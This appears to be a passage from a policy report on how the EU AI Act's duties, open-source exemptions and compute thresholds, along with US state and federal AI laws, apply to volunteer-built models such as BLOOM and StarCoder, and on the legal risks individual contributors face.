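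The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks). The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has others develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission enforces these rules. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as putting it on the market, and the developer, not the host, is the provider.

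When a collaboration builds a model, the provider is usually its coordinator, but it can be the collaboration itself, depending on the facts. The most likely provider of BLOOM is Hugging Face, which coordinated BigScience. For StarCoder, it could be Hugging Face, ServiceNow or both. EleutherAI is now an institute that can be held responsible for its own models. Most well-known grassroots models therefore have an organisation that the Commission could contact.

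A purely volunteer project might fall outside the rules altogether. Under the Act, a developer puts a model on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free. The Commission doesn't explain when a free upload by volunteers is commercial. It changed its proposed size threshold after noticing that several of the smallest models among its examples were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it thought should not be in scope. Students who publish a model for research have a good case for being exempt, but Hugging Face would have a weaker one because it is a company whose business depends on people using its site.

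These duties cover models only. LAION owes nothing under them for LAION-5B, and Masakhane owes nothing for its datasets.

### What open-source models are excused from

The Act excuses open-source models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
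| Give information to developers who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy must explain how the project finds and obeys owners' objections to data mining. This would be familiar to BigCode, which already ran an opt-out. A German non-profit's duty is less clear, since the Hamburg judges in Kneschke v. LAION held that research organisations may mine works despite such objections. The training summary follows an official template and should be easy for projects like BigScience, which published a paper about its corpus.

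To qualify, a project must publish the model's weights, design and instructions for use, and must not charge for access. Collecting users' personal details counts as a kind of payment unless the details serve only to keep the model secure, so a project with gated access has to be careful about which details it requests. It may verify users' identities but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. A model licence that charged only users in rich countries, as NOODL does for data, would not qualify.

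### Does a RAIL count as an open-source licence?

A RAIL probably counts if its forbidden uses are few and seriously harmful. The guidelines let developers add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, though they otherwise allow hardly any conditions on use beyond giving credit and sharing on similar terms. The safety terms must be proportionate to the risk and must not unfairly single out particular groups of users.

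BigCode's ban on malware should pass this test easily. BigScience's rule that users must always disclose machine-written text is more doubtful, because it also covers harmless private messages. BigCode's licence as a whole is more likely to pass than BigScience's, because it narrowed several of BigScience's restrictions. But the guidelines don't mention RAILs by name and aren't binding, so only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question.

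The consultancy inno3 objects to this flexibility, warning in *Open source and AI* that the Act's minimal definition invites "open washing", in which developers call a model open while restricting how people use it. The stakes are modest for BLOOM, because if its licence didn't qualify, the provider would owe documentation that BigScience has largely published already.

### Working out whether a model is large enough

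The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developers used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the open-source exemptions no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable or influential as the most advanced models.

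For large language models, the guidelines accept the estimate already used for Covenant-72B, six times the weights times the training tokens:

| Model | Calculation | FLOP | Above 10²³? | Increase needed to reach 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma, longer training run | 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | No | 119-fold |
| StarCoderBase | 6 × 15.5 billion × 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10²² | Just below | 108-fold |
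| BLOOM | 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Yes | 26-fold |
| Covenant-72B | 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | 21-fold |

StarCoderBase is only 7% below the lower threshold, while the Commission accepts estimates that are up to 30% out. It also lets developers work from the hardware instead, by multiplying the chips' running time by their top speed and by the share of that speed they actually achieved. In an example with the type of chip that BigCode used, the Commission assumes a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second and a share of 50%. With the same assumptions, StarCoderBase comes out well above the threshold:

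320,256 hours × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion × 50% ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two methods would give the same result if BigCode's chips had averaged 27% of their top speed, which is plausible for a large run. A project this close to the threshold should measure its chips' actual speed before concluding that it has no legal duties.

Marin's 535-billion-weight model is probably between the two thresholds, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The "A23B" in its name indicates that it uses about 23 billion weights for each token. Based on those weights alone, training would pass the lower threshold after about 725 billion tokens and the upper one after some 72 trillion, twice as many as any model in the Commission's examples used.

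### Adapted models and old ones

Volunteers who adapt another developer's model become providers only if they change it significantly. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is significant if the training for it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If volunteers can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with seven billion weights and no systemic risk, this substitute limit is equivalent to training on about 800 billion tokens. Few adaptations use nearly that much, so projects like SpeakLeash that build on a company's weights will usually have no duties as providers. A project that does exceed the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

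Developers who released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This applies to BLOOM, whose volunteers left long ago, so Hugging Face would probably have to write its copyright policy and training summary. The Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain an old model when that is impossible, or to recover information about its data when that would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify such gaps. Covenant-72B came out in 2026, so its developers get no extra time.

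### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to inspect models, restrict access and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A volunteer group with no turnover therefore faces the same €15 million ceiling as a medium-sized company, although the Commission considers the circumstances when setting a fine.

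The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). There is no sign that it has opened a case against a grassroots project.

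Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, call for full enforcement, up to removing models from the market. Removing an open-weight model would only stop new downloads. The letter also urges the EU to independently check providers' claims about computing and test results, which would be fairly easy for projects that publish their training records.

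EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the main changes, none of which affects the open-source exemption for general-purpose models. From December 2026, the amended Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems released under an open-source licence. The ban applies to finished AI systems, so it is most relevant to volunteers who run an image generator for the public.

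### Why American state laws miss volunteer projects

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, based on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, compare their thresholds. BigScience would have failed every test:

| Test | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | BigScience |
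| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Yearly revenue, for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |

Being based abroad wouldn't exempt a larger project from the state laws, which cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In 100 days, a volunteer network as large as Folding@home at its peak could pass the EU's upper threshold but not the American one.

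A project that met the computing threshold would have legal duties even without revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about its model, provide a way to contact it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois requires those reports within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois will require them to hire independent auditors from 2028.

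A sponsor's revenue could bring a volunteer project under California's heaviest duties. These apply to developers that train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting the revenue of any organisation that controls them. BigCode's sponsor, ServiceNow, earns far more than that, so the duties would apply if BigCode trained a model that large and the state treated ServiceNow as the developer.

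California's legislators narrowed their bill before passing it. To address opponents' concerns, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluded models below the computing threshold, among other changes, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The definitions may change again, because a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, after hearing from groups that include the open-source community.

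### Federal proposals

The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Levi and colleagues, but Congress had not replaced them with a federal law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

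Whether these bills would affect volunteers depends on which models they end up covering. Requiring approval before release matters especially for open weights, because nobody can recall them later. Liability for third-party harm would also be hard on a project that can't see how people use its model.

### Do the exemptions protect research or let everyone off?

The Commission gives two reasons for excusing open-source models: they help research and the economy, and publishing their weights, design and instructions already makes them fairly transparent. The first reason is strong for volunteer projects. BigScience had no budget for licensed text or a compliance department, and a rule that only companies could afford to follow would leave research on large models to companies.

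The second reason is weaker. The Commission acknowledges that releasing a model under an open licence may not reveal much about its training data, which is why it kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a summary. A company that publishes its weights but hardly anything about its data can claim the same exemption as a project that documents every source.

The argument against exemptions is that they leave nobody answerable. Open projects based outside the EU are exempt from the duty to appoint an EU representative, whom the authorities could otherwise contact. If an informal group on Discord publishes a harmful model and then breaks up, a victim may have nobody to write to. The group would also have had no duty to keep records of its tests, so investigators might never learn what it knew.

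This is a fair objection, but the Act requires risk tests only for models in the systemic risk category, whether their weights are open or closed, so the exemption is not what spares volunteers from safety testing. Critics who worry about dangerous abilities should therefore look first at the thresholds. The Commission calls computing "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. The clearest gap is that volunteers could adapt a strong company model by training it on specialist biology with a tiny fraction of its original computing, which might add real danger without making them providers.

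Making sure that volunteer projects can be contacted would be easier. California already requires even small frontier developers to publish a way to reach them. The EU could require the same for every open general-purpose model, and volunteers could comply with little more than an email address that somebody checks.

### What individual contributors risk

The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability, so national law mostly decides who pays if a project causes harm. No court seems to have held an unpaid contributor to a grassroots model personally liable, and each contributor's risk depends on what they did.

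Suppose ten friends train a model without forming an organisation. Marek downloads thousands of copyrighted books for it, so a publisher could sue him for making the copies. Jo signs the contract for rented chips, so the chip company could demand payment from Jo. Ines uploads the finished model under her own name. The AI Act allows an individual to be a provider, and she might be one if her upload counts as commercial. The other seven improve the code and face much less legal risk, although courts in some countries might treat the group as a partnership and make every member responsible for its debts, especially if it hoped to earn money.

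A disclaimer in the model's licence wouldn't bind the publisher or a stranger harmed by someone using the model, because neither accepted the licence.

Forming a legal entity moves much of this risk away from individuals. Kneschke sued LAION, a registered association, not the volunteers who wrote its software. BigScience never formed a legal entity, so company researchers who had joined as individuals might have faced a dispute without their employers' help. But an entity doesn't protect anyone from criminal law, and a volunteer who knowingly keeps illegal images can still face prosecution.

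A group that doesn't want to found an organisation can ask an existing non-profit to sign its contracts and publish its model. The non-profit would then probably be the provider, so it would have good reason to want a say in what the group releases.
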